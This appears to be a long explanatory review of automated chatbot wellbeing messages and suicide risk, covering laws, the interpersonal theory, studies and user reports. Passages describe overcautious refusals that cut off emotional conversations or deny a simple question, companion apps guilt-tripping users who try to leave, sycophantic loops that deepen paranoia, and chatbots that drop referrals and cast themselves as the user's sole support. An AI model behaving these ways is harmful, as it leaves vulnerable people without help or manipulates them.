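# Automated wellbeing messages and suicide risk: the evidence and how to study it

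## What wellbeing messages are and what the question asks

If you are thinking about suicide, or are worried about someone who is, you can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Elsewhere, you can call the local emergency number or a national crisis line.

A wellbeing message, also commonly called a nudge, is an unrequested automated message that comments on a user's mood, state or behaviour or suggests a change in it. Chatbots, phone apps and social platforms send these messages to very large numbers of people. Most of these people are in no danger, but a few are suicidal, and nobody yet knows whether the messages make suicide more or less likely for them. No published study appears to have measured how a chatbot's wellbeing messages affect suicidal behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from similar interventions,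 such as the text messages that some hospitals send to patients after a suicide attempt. How well that evidence applies depends on how similar the two kinds of message are, and wellbeing messages vary widely.

### Five kinds of message

A *break reminder* suggests that the user stop, rest or sleep. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI added one to its chatbot ChatGPT for long sessions. The pop-up pictured in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the question "is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", which concerns what users think of the reminders rather than what happens to users afterwards. In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls, including quiet hours during which a teenager cannot use ChatGPT.

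A *non-human reminder* is a message to the user that the chatbot is not a person. New York State has required companion chatbots to show one since November 2025, though some researchers argue that it could harm a lonely user who relies on the chatbot.

A *comment on mood* is a message about how the user seems to be doing. For example, the instructions Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in August 2025 directed the model to share its concern openly when a user showed possible signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality.

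A *crisis referral* directs a person to a helpline or other emergency support. On Claude.ai, it is a banner that offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for the user's country. Anthropic gets the contacts from ThroughLine, which keeps a verified list of services in more than 170 countries.

A *scheduled check-in* arrives at a set time, whether or not the person is using the product. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot that its maker withdrew in 2025, prompted users daily to report how they felt. Of the five kinds of message, this one most resembles the *caring contact*, a brief, supportive message that a clinic sends on a schedule after a crisis without asking the recipient for anything. The resemblance is only partial because check-ins like Woebot's ask people to report their mood.

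A single notice can combine two kinds. California's required notice for children, for instance, is a break reminder and a non-human reminder in one.

### What sets a message off

The trigger determines who receives a message and when, so it matters as much as the wording. ChatGPT's break reminder depends on the length of the session. A timer ignores what the user has been writing about, so someone debugging code and someone in despair get the same pop-up if both stay long enough.

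Users can also set the timer themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced Reflect, a dashboard of a person's own Claude use, on 9 July 2026. It lets users choose quiet hours or schedule a nudge to take a break. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose a daily amount of time and, when they reach it, can stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. These reminders are borderline cases under the definition because the recipient asked for them. People who switch them on have already decided that they want a limit, and they may differ in other ways from people who never open the settings.

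Reflect also produces a monthly recap of the user's habits, but only when the user opens the page. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the recap never leads with distress-related topics or gives counts for them, and support resources may appear alongside. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports TechCrunch's criticism that the dashboard makes Claude feel indispensable by displaying everything it has done for a person. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, responded to the general concern by saying that the company built the tool to improve people's use of Claude, not to lengthen it.

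A law can require these messages to appear on a timer. The interval is then the same for every product the law covers, and the company has little freedom to withhold the message from people it might upset.

Crisis referrals usually depend on a classifier, a small model that picks out a certain type of text in a conversation. Typically it scores the text, and the message appears when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may see the banner too. Classifiers miss some people at risk and flag others who are not. Still, the messages they trigger go to people who have just written something that looks like distress, a very different group from those who get messages triggered by a timer.

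The remaining trigger is the model's own trained habit, in which case it can be hard to say that anyone decided to send the message. In May 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude had given hundreds of Reddit users unprompted bedtime advice, in some cases several times in one night. One user wrote that it often came at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found the advice thoughtful and others annoying. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied on X that it was a "character tic" the company hoped to fix in future models. The post was not a formal explanation, and the outside experts Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted could only guess at the cause. One suggested that the model was repeating phrases from its training text. Another suggested hidden instructions, or a habit of wrapping up when a conversation nears the limit of what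 the model can take in.

The episode matters for research because this kind of advice appears within an ordinary reply. A banner or pop-up can leave a clear record of when it appeared, but a company would probably have to search conversations to find out who received bedtime advice.

### What the laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). It requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The notice must come at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours during it. The requirement covers adults as well as children. Section 1701 also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to show a notice referring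 the user to a crisis service such as 988 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025). Neither Section 1701 nor Section 1702 mentions breaks.

California's governor signed SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, on 13 October 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the full text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Operators may not offer a companion chatbot to users of any age without a protocol that includes referring those who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line.

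An adult who talks all night to a plainly artificial companion app therefore gets a reminder every three hours in New York, but the app need not send any in California. The California text gives no reason for the three-hour interval. It requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but no evidence that the notices themselves help. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but these counts will not show what happened to the recipients.

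California amended that law on 10 September 2026 by enacting SB 1119, also called Adam's Law (CalMatters, 2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the rules for known minors, including the three-hour notice, and replaces them with a longer list of duties from 1 July 2027. Operators that admit children will have to provide "usage reminders" at no stated interval and repeat periodically that the chatbot is an AI. By default, they must also end a child's session after one hour, cap daily use at two hours and switch off push notifications; only a parent can change those settings. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent, if that is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. California statutes usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, and if the deletion does too, the three-hour notice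 will lapse six months before its replacement begins.

Other states passed chatbot laws in 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, compares the Oregon and Washington statutes with California's SB 243. The table also includes New York.

| State | In force | Non-human reminder | Break reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | All users, at the start and every three hours | None |
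| California (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Adults only if the chatbot could pass for human; known minors every three hours | Known minors, every three hours |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | 1 January 2027 | Adults only if the chatbot could pass for human; known or suspected minors every three hours | Known or suspected minors, every three hours |
| Washington (HB 2225) | 1 January 2027 | All users, at the start and every three hours; minors every hour | None |

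All four require crisis referrals. Oregon goes furthest by also requiring operators to plan a further intervention for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the helpline details. Gluck points out that the statute does not define this intervention.

Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted eleven states with such laws by June 2026, with a twelfth, Hawaii, awaiting its governor's signature. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours, for all users, that the chatbot is not human. Idaho and Nebraska limit the three-hour rule to minors, and Connecticut has the same intervals as Washington. New York's legislature passed a further bill on chatbots and minors in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions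 in NY Bill* (2026).

China has taken a similar approach. SiliconANGLE (2025) described draft rules from December 2025 that would require providers of human-like chatbots to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to build systems to assess users' emotions. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

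American legislators have been much less favorable to scheduled check-ins. California's new default will block push notifications to children unless a parent allows them. An earlier text of Washington's bill, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), listed prompting a minor to return for emotional support among "manipulative engagement techniques". There are good reasons to distrust a companion app that prompts a lonely teenager to come back, but the laws discourage the kind of message most similar to those researchers have tested in trials, while requiring reminders whose effect on suicide nobody has measured.

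### How many people, and which outcome

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate comes to roughly 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying that figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. OpenAI also cautioned that conversations this rare are hard to detect and count.

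The estimate describes what people type, which is some distance from what they go on to do. Four outcomes need separating:

- *Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan.
- *Self-harm* means deliberate injury or poisoning of oneself, whatever the intent.
- A *suicide attempt* is self-harm that the person survives and that involved at least some intent to die.
- *Suicide* is death from self-harm with that intent.

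Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it, and most who attempt it survive. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023 and 1.5 million attempted it. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide that year.

A message could therefore change one outcome without changing another. It might briefly relieve distress for thousands of people with passing suicidal thoughts but not help the few who are close to an attempt. It might also lead users to stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, which would lower the company's count of worrying conversations without reducing the danger. Trials often count self-harm because deaths are too few to compare, which is reasonable as long as readers don't treat a result about self-harm as a result about death.

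### The causal question

The question, put exactly, is this: would this person's risk have differed had the message been absent, worded differently or sent at another time?

To make that definite, fix a person, a moment, an outcome and a period. Take a user who is chatting at two in the morning, and let the outcome be self-harm within the next 30 days. Write R(message) for the probability of that outcome if the message appears at that moment, and R(none) for the probability if the moment passes without it. The effect of the message is

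R(message) − R(none).

A negative number means that the message protects this person, and a positive one means that it does harm. But the user either gets the message or does not, so one of the two quantities is always missing, and no amount of detail about the case can supply it. Researchers can estimate an average effect over many people by comparing a group that got the message with a similar group that did not. That average can hide harm, because a message that prevents self-harm in ten people and provokes it in ten others has an average effect of zero.

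The two groups have to be similar. People who see Anthropic's crisis banner very likely go on to harm themselves more often than people who never see it, because the classifier selected them based on what they had written. That difference would exist even if the banner had no effect or helped.

The effect of a wellbeing message depends on what it is compared with, even when the groups match perfectly. Suppose that 100,000 users write something that sets off a classifier. If the chatbot carries on as though nothing had happened, 60 of them harm themselves in the following month. If a banner with a helpline appears, 50 do. If the chatbot connects them straight to a counsellor, 40 do. Someone could then be right to call the banner protective, because ten fewer users harm themselves than if the chatbot had carried on. Someone else could be right to call it a harmful choice, because ten more do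 than if the chatbot had connected them to a counsellor.

People in a "no message" group may still be referred to help, because Anthropic trains Claude to point people with suicidal thoughts towards helplines, professionals or trusted friends. An experiment that removed only the banner would therefore measure the effect of adding a second referral to the one in Claude's replies.

For a break reminder, the comparison is between how the user's night goes if they continue the conversation and how it goes if they stop. Users who ignore the reminder or never see it may continue a conversation that is calming them down or making things worse, while those who follow it may sleep, ring a friend or lie awake alone. For children in California, the comparison will change again in July 2027, when long sessions will be cut off after an hour by default.

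Studies need to compare different wordings and timings. "Get some rest" at two in the morning is a different intervention from the same words at half past eight, and a null result for one would not show that the other has no effect. The effect of one more notice also differs from the effect of a rule that requires notices every three hours all night, because someone who reaches the fourth notice has already had three. A New York operator cannot lawfully test that rule against no notice, only against shorter intervals or other wordings. This is one reason researchers may use differences between state laws as natural experiments.

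## How a message could raise or lower risk

A wellbeing message can affect suicide risk only by changing something that comes before suicidal behaviour, such as how alone a person feels, whether they contact anyone or how well they sleep. A message could plausibly raise risk in four ways and lower it in four others. Researchers have tested hardly any of these on chatbot users, but each implies that certain people will react in certain ways, so a study could disprove it.

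### The interpersonal theory of suicide

The psychologist Thomas Joiner set out the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005, and *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) restated it in a testable form. The theory centres on two states of mind. *Thwarted belongingness* is an unmet need for connection, which combines loneliness with a lack of mutually caring relationships. *Perceived burdensomeness* is the belief that one is a liability to other people, together with self-hatred. Van Orden and colleagues hold that this belief is mistaken in the vast majority of cases, if not all, and that therapy can change it.

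According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, feeling that one doesn't belong or is a burden can lead to a passive wish to be dead. The wish becomes active when someone feels both at once and sees no prospect of either changing. Acting on it also requires a lowered fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain, which people acquire through repeated painful or frightening experiences. A pop-up could hardly change that fear or tolerance, so any effect on risk would have to come through belonging, burdensomeness or hopelessness.

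Van Orden and colleagues expect both states to vary over time. Someone's sense of belonging depends partly on their mood and on how readily they interpret other people's behaviour as rejection, so a brief message could plausibly affect it. But the researchers also expect suicidal thoughts mainly when the lack of belonging is prolonged, which is a reason to doubt that a single message would raise or lower risk much.

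The same message can raise or lower either state. If a chatbot gives lonely users a helpline number, one may take it as a sign that somebody is willing to listen, while another may conclude that even the chatbot wants to pass them on. Someone who feels like a burden to their family may find it easier to talk to a stranger whose job is to listen, or may worry about taking a place that somebody else needs.

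Van Orden and colleagues describe an experiment in which people led to expect a lonely future became keener to connect with others. However, they did not seek out a person who had rejected them or people they would not meet face to face. If chatbot users react similarly, someone who feels rejected by a chatbot may be more willing to see a friend than to ring a helpline. This is a large extrapolation from a laboratory result about a mild, artificial form of exclusion.

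*The emperor's new clothes* (2019) objects that the theory's three internal factors cannot explain suicide, which depends heavily on a person's circumstances. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* found no test of the complete theory in adolescents, the group that many chatbot laws aim to protect. Still, the theory is useful here because it predicts that a message that only made people lonelier would be dangerous mainly to those who already felt like a burden. This fits an earlier study by Van Orden's group, in which even people who scored very high on thwarted belongingness had no more suicidal thoughts than usual unless they also felt like a burden.

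### The argument against non-human reminders

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky" in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It is an opinion paper and reports no experiment, although The Independent called it a study in "One of the key ways that we protect people from AI".

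The laws requiring reminders assume that people will depend less on a chatbot if they remember what it is. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reply that people in relationships with chatbots already know, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The two had earlier studied users of Replika, a companion chatbot that its maker openly advertises as AI. Some had formed long friendships or romances with it knowing it was AI, as Laestadius explained in Kokal's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026). If ignorance did not cause these attachments, reminding users that the chatbot is AI should not end them.

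Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might strengthen a user's attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them, tease them or turn others against them. A reminder could reinforce that expectation and encourage them to reveal more. Confiding in a companion, human or not, tends to make people feel closer to it. In Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), Campos-Castillo said that more disclosure also increases the risk to privacy, because companion apps lack the legal confidentiality that protects conversations with a therapist.

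Reminding users that a chatbot is not a person could also cause distress. Some users take comfort from the chatbot but are sad that it is not a person, and a reminder draws their attention to this. Those with no other support may then feel more alone. In terms of the interpersonal theory, the reminder increases thwarted belongingness by implying that the relationship is not mutual.

The most serious concern is that a user who is told the chatbot does not exist in this reality may think of dying as a way to join it. Campos-Castillo mentioned a young person who had expressed such a wish before dying by suicide. She also pointed to online communities whose members try to "shift" into alternative realities, sometimes using chatbots, but said that outside stress and mental health struggles might explain both the interest in shifting and the chatbot use.

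The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Several studies support the claim that people can be attached to something they know is artificial, but they don't show whether a well-timed reminder weakens that attachment. The disclosure step combines the findings that people confide in chatbots because they are not human and that confiding creates closeness, but neither finding shows that a reminder makes anyone confide more. The idea of joining the chatbot has the least support, since one person's wish to do so cannot show that a reminder prompted it, and suicide never has a single cause.

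Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they want research into when chatbots should send or pause them. Laestadius would also ban chatbots from lying about being human.

### The case for reminders

Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, of the research institute Data & Society, argued for frequent reminders that chatbots are not human in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025). They accept that most people already know this, but argue that a single disclosure at the start is not enough because attachment builds over repeated conversations with a product whose designers want people to keep talking. They also want the reminders to state the system's limits, and chatbots to direct people in danger to crisis lines, clinics and professionals. They describe these measures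 as ordinary product design for reducing harm.

Other supporters of reminders are concerned about deception. *Tool or Companion?* argues that warm, human-like design exploits anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things, and that treating chatbots as companions may endanger vulnerable people. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, warns of "counterfeit people" that users may take for real ones. Users who have been fooled would learn something from a reminder, so the objection that users already know they are talking to a machine does not apply to them. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include these reminders.

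A reminder that led people to anthropomorphise a chatbot less might also reduce its influence on them, and a three-week trial offers some indirect support for this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted more connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

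That inference has two problems. The researchers randomised who used the chatbot but not how human it seemed, so something else about these users may explain the larger effects. A weaker influence would also reduce benefits as well as harms. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, also cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent; seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. Telling users that a chatbot is not human does not make it seem less intelligent.

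The main disagreement is over whether a reminder that a chatbot is not human can change the feelings of someone who already knows this. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know it and still feel that the chatbot is a bit sentient. Supporters could reply that this is why reminders are needed, because people's feelings may drift from what they know during a long conversation. But a reminder is most likely to hurt the people whose feelings have drifted furthest, and one strong enough to loosen their attachment may well upset them too.

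### Rejection, shame and concealment

Referrals and sudden changes of tone could cause a different kind of harm. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for what may happen when a safety rule cuts off an emotional conversation. A user who has confided in the chatbot and come to feel safe with it suddenly gets a scripted reply, and may feel abandoned or ashamed and become less willing to seek help elsewhere. People with a history of rejection, trauma or depression would be the most vulnerable to this.

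Ni and Yang propose that chatbots acknowledge the person's feelings, explain their own limits and offer a choice of next steps. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and they want trials to check whether the gentler approach keeps people in dangerous conversations for longer.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Several users described refusals as a sudden loss of support, even when the chatbot only changed the subject. One professional expected someone who felt hopeless to conclude that even the AI did not want to help. Yet when survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. On average, they expected slight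 harm at first and almost no lasting effect, even though most of the examples came from online complaints. These ratings are opinions about other people's experiences, and the averages may hide serious harm to a few.

This pathway applies mainly to messages that stop the conversation or change its tone, because a banner beside an otherwise unchanged conversation takes nothing away from the user. Even a kind interruption can come at a bad moment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that therapy requires people to stay with distressing material, and that models trained to be safe disrupt this.

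A mistaken comment can cause shame or anger. Tang and colleagues interviewed a man who had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to his information. A comment that someone seems manic or unwell could hurt more, especially if it is wrong. In Van Orden and colleagues' theory of suicide, self-blame and shame are signs of the self-hatred within perceived burdensomeness.

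Anger may instead lead to *psychological reactance*, the urge to resist pressure and reassert one's freedom, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. A person who would have gone to bed at midnight may stay up because a chatbot told them to sleep. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees was indignant that a chatbot he regarded as a friend would limit what they could discuss. If reactance explains such responses, forceful or repeated instructions should provoke more of it than an offer that gives the person a real choice. A professional in the same study suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use. Usually reactance only leads someone to ignore a reminder, but it becomes dangerous when they start to reject the helpline along with the chatbot's advice.

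People can also learn from these messages to hide suicidal thoughts. A user who mentions suicide and then sees a banner can work out which words set it off. Next time they may switch to another chatbot, or avoid those words so that the chatbot responds without detecting the danger. The harm would be greatest if the person also stopped telling other people. In human care, one professional told Tang and colleagues that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client sometimes decides to tell her nothing more. She can hope to rebuild that trust in later sessions, an opportunity that a pop-up doesn't provide.

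### How a message could protect

A message might lower risk by interrupting a feedback loop between the user and the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to affirm what users believe, which makes users more confident, and that users' next messages then push the chatbot further in the same direction. They simulated 300 conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one playing the user and the other the chatbot, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation involved no real people, and applying it to suicidal despair assumes that despair escalates in the same way. But if such loops occur, a message that prompts a break would give the user time to calm down or ask someone else's opinion.

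Timers have an advantage over safety filters because they do not need to detect a gradual drift in beliefs. According to Dohnány and colleagues, filters catch openly dangerous content but are relatively insensitive to this drift. The weakness of timers is that the old conversation is still there when the user comes back, so the loop may resume.

The message might also make someone feel cared for. Van Orden and colleagues suggest that caring letters work by reducing loneliness. An automated message might do the same, but in their account belonging requires lasting relationships in which each person cares for the other, and a user cannot look after a chatbot in return. A recipient who knows that a timer produced the message may see no care in it. People who believe that a human team chose to check on them might respond differently.

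A message can lower risk most directly by telling someone how to reach human help. A phone number at the right moment may be enough for a person who is willing to talk but does not know whom to call. Many others will refuse help. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek it, a pattern psychologists call *help negation*, so the people in most danger may be the least likely to follow a referral.

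In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In each conversation, a simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at first, but some stopped much sooner than others. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a model, the newer version stopped sooner.

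A chatbot's persistence alone is a poor measure of care. In an audit that used scripted users, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2%. But chatbots that sooner stopped referring users to outside help also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which could replace human help instead of leading to it. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 asked about barriers such as a bad past experience or a fear that a helpline would send the police. Someone might accept help after talking through such a worry, but an audit with scripted users cannot show how often that happens. The researchers also tested the models without the banners and other protections that a consumer app may add.

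A message could also affect risk through sleep. Van Orden and colleagues list agitation and sleep problems among the risk factors for suicide, though fewer studies support these than support isolation or a previous attempt. A message that persuades an exhausted person to stop typing could improve their mood and judgment by the morning. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, and 16% said they simply went to sleep afterwards. The researchers read this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, but one of these respondents had gone to sleep after a frustrating exchange in which the chatbot kept recommending a helpline. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the conversations helped people sleep or they would have gone to bed anyway.

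Each pathway would affect some people more than others. Comparing users who got a message with similar users who did not could produce evidence against any of these pathways.

| Pathway | Who it would affect most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A non-human reminder deepens isolation | Isolated people attached to a chatbot, especially if they feel like a burden | These users feel no lonelier after a reminder |
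| A referral or change of tone feels like rejection | People who have just confided and have few others to turn to | They feel no more rejected and seek help at least as often |
| A mistaken comment causes shame or anger | People whom the system misjudges, especially if they already feel ashamed | They report no more shame or anger and do not resist help more |
| The user learns to hide suicidal thoughts | People who fear judgment, the police or losing the chatbot | They remain just as open in later chats and in confidential interviews |
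| A break interrupts a spiral | People whose long conversations feed paranoia or despair | Their beliefs and mood worsen just as much |
| The message shows care | Lonely people who believe that someone stands behind it | They feel no more cared for or connected |
| A referral leads to human help | People who are willing to talk but do not know where to turn | They contact services or friends no more often |
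| The user gets more sleep | People whom the conversation is keeping awake | They sleep no longer or better |

### One message, three readers

Suppose a timer sends three people the same message at two in the morning: "It's late, and I'm only an AI. Maybe it's time to get some rest."

The first is a programmer trying to fix a bug. She may go to bed, or she may feel patronised and carry on for another hour. Her risk of suicide was already very low, so the message barely changes it either way.

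The second is a man who talks to a companion app every night because he has nobody else. If a reminder gets him to log off and sleep, he might have enough energy to ring his sister the next day. But the words "only an AI" may remind him that nobody is awake with him, and if he also believes that he is a burden, the interpersonal theory predicts a higher risk than from loneliness alone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when people tried to say goodbye, so he may also be pressured to stay when he tries to follow the reminder.

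The third person has just told the chatbot that she plans to end her life. Sleep could help her get through the worst hours, since an acute crisis often passes. But the message was sent on a timer regardless of what she wrote, and she may read a suggestion to rest as a dismissal. If she closes the app, she may be alone when she most needs company. She needs someone to ask directly whether she is safe and to connect her with a person now. A professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues explained that clinicians ask about a person's plan and intent to judge how urgently to act.

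The same question would puzzle the programmer. If 990 of every 1,000 recipients are like her, the company's user ratings will mostly reflect their opinion of bedtime advice, and the message could score well even if it put the third woman at greater risk that night.

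## Reports from users and cases of suicide

Some users describe reactions like these, and others say that a chatbot kept them alive. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that hotline prompts kept appearing when they wrote about their own life without asking for help. The prompts interrupted the conversation and left the user more distressed and angry. The user wanted a way to switch them off.

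The social worker Stacey Freedenthal collected testimony on both sides in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). One reader commented that they had confided in their wife, who left, and then in their family, who began calling the police. When they finally tried Google's Gemini, it only gave them a hotline that they already resented. A referral can't give such a person new information, and it may confirm their belief that nobody will listen.

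Other people told Freedenthal or wrote publicly that ChatGPT had saved their lives. One was a software engineer whose suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm every three minutes and tried to survive until the next one. She eventually told ChatGPT that she had decided to die, and it answered her reasons one by one, drawing on what she had said in earlier conversations. A woman who had lost her partner to suicide wrote that ChatGPT helped her more than any hotline. In a study that Freedenthal cites, 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it.

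Freedenthal believes the people she has spoken to, but warns that anecdotes do not generalise and that at least one viral story, in which ChatGPT supposedly saved someone's life during a heart attack, was a hoax. Even when an account is sincere, it is unclear what would have happened without the chatbot, since most people who seriously consider suicide never attempt it.

The positive accounts also provide little evidence about wellbeing messages, because in most of them the user credits a long, responsive conversation. The bereaved woman valued being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police or alerting others. Her story is evidence that talking to a chatbot can feel lifesaving, but it provides little support for adding a helpline banner.

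### Claude's long conversation reminder

Some of the angriest complaints about mental-health remarks concern Anthropic's "long conversation reminder", a block of instructions that the company adds to the end of a user's message in long chats with Claude. Anthropic's *system prompts* for its autumn 2025 models confirm that the reminder existed and explain that Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations, but they do not include the reminder's text.

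Bernard Fitzgerald, a critic of the reminder, quotes parts of it in *The Long Conversation Problem*. By his account, they include instructions for Claude not to open a reply with praise, to evaluate users' theories critically, to give honest feedback even when unwelcome, and to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if it noticed signs of mental illness. The last instruction matches a sentence in Anthropic's published prompts word for word, which makes the quotation credible.

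Anthropic wrote the reminder for Claude, so it leads to a wellbeing message only if Claude then tells the user that it is concerned. But many users could read the reminder in Claude's visible reasoning, and Fitzgerald says that they felt watched and judged. One user wrote that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Fitzgerald also claims that the reminder causes self-doubt and is especially harmful to people with a history of mental illness. The essay includes no count of affected users or measure of their health, so it supports the complaint about trust much better than the claim of psychological harm.

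Users disliked both seeing the instruction and Claude's colder tone afterwards, and a study would need to separate these two complaints. Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to remove the reminder and rely on safety measures that users cannot see. That might stop people from feeling watched, but if the hidden measures also made Claude colder, users would find the change harder to explain.

In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also criticised inserting instructions into long chats, arguing that it damages trust. Mowshowitz objected to a separate set of instructions that listed "talking to you helps" among the signs of dependency, but did not expect a disaster from either, and acknowledged that people inside the company know more about the risks.

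Anthropic kept the reminder but changed some of the instructions around it. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page with the English prompts, includes a version dated 18 January 2026 that still lists the reminder and adds a sentence explaining its purpose. The mental-health passage in that prompt is softer than the one from autumn 2025. It still tells Claude to share its concerns openly, but no longer to do so "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing". The prompt also states that reasonable disagreements with Claude do not count as detachment from reality, which would address one fear of users with unusual ideas. It is unclear whether Anthropic also rewrote the reminder, because this prompt does not include its text either.

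### What interviews add

Interviews give more context than forum posts because researchers can ask what happened before and after a message. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people from eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health, most often Inflection's Pi. Most reported benefits, but a majority also said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and redirections to professionals, disrupted a place where they otherwise felt safe.

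Li, an 18-year-old in Britain, said that being rejected after showing strong emotion felt like losing the "last chance to talk to people". A.D., a 25-year-old American, began avoiding certain subjects after the system flagged one of his messages. His account is direct evidence that a safety message can lead someone to censor themselves, but it does not show that he concealed suicidal thoughts or confided less in other people.

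Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, told a chatbot that she was depressed, and it advised her to speak to a professional. She replied that she had already called a crisis line and it had not helped. The chatbot kept answering that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person, and she had to argue with it to get any comfort. Those answers were in effect reminders that it was not human, but they did not weaken her attachment. She told it that it was better than a person because it listened.

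In the same study, another user seems to have welcomed a referral. A 44-year-old American with the pseudonym AirGee, who described Pi as essential to surviving a series of losses, said that it encouraged them to talk to their therapist when things got "too dark". AirGee already had a therapist, whereas Anna had tried a crisis line and got no help. That difference might explain why similar advice comforted one person and frustrated the other, but two interviews are too few to test this.

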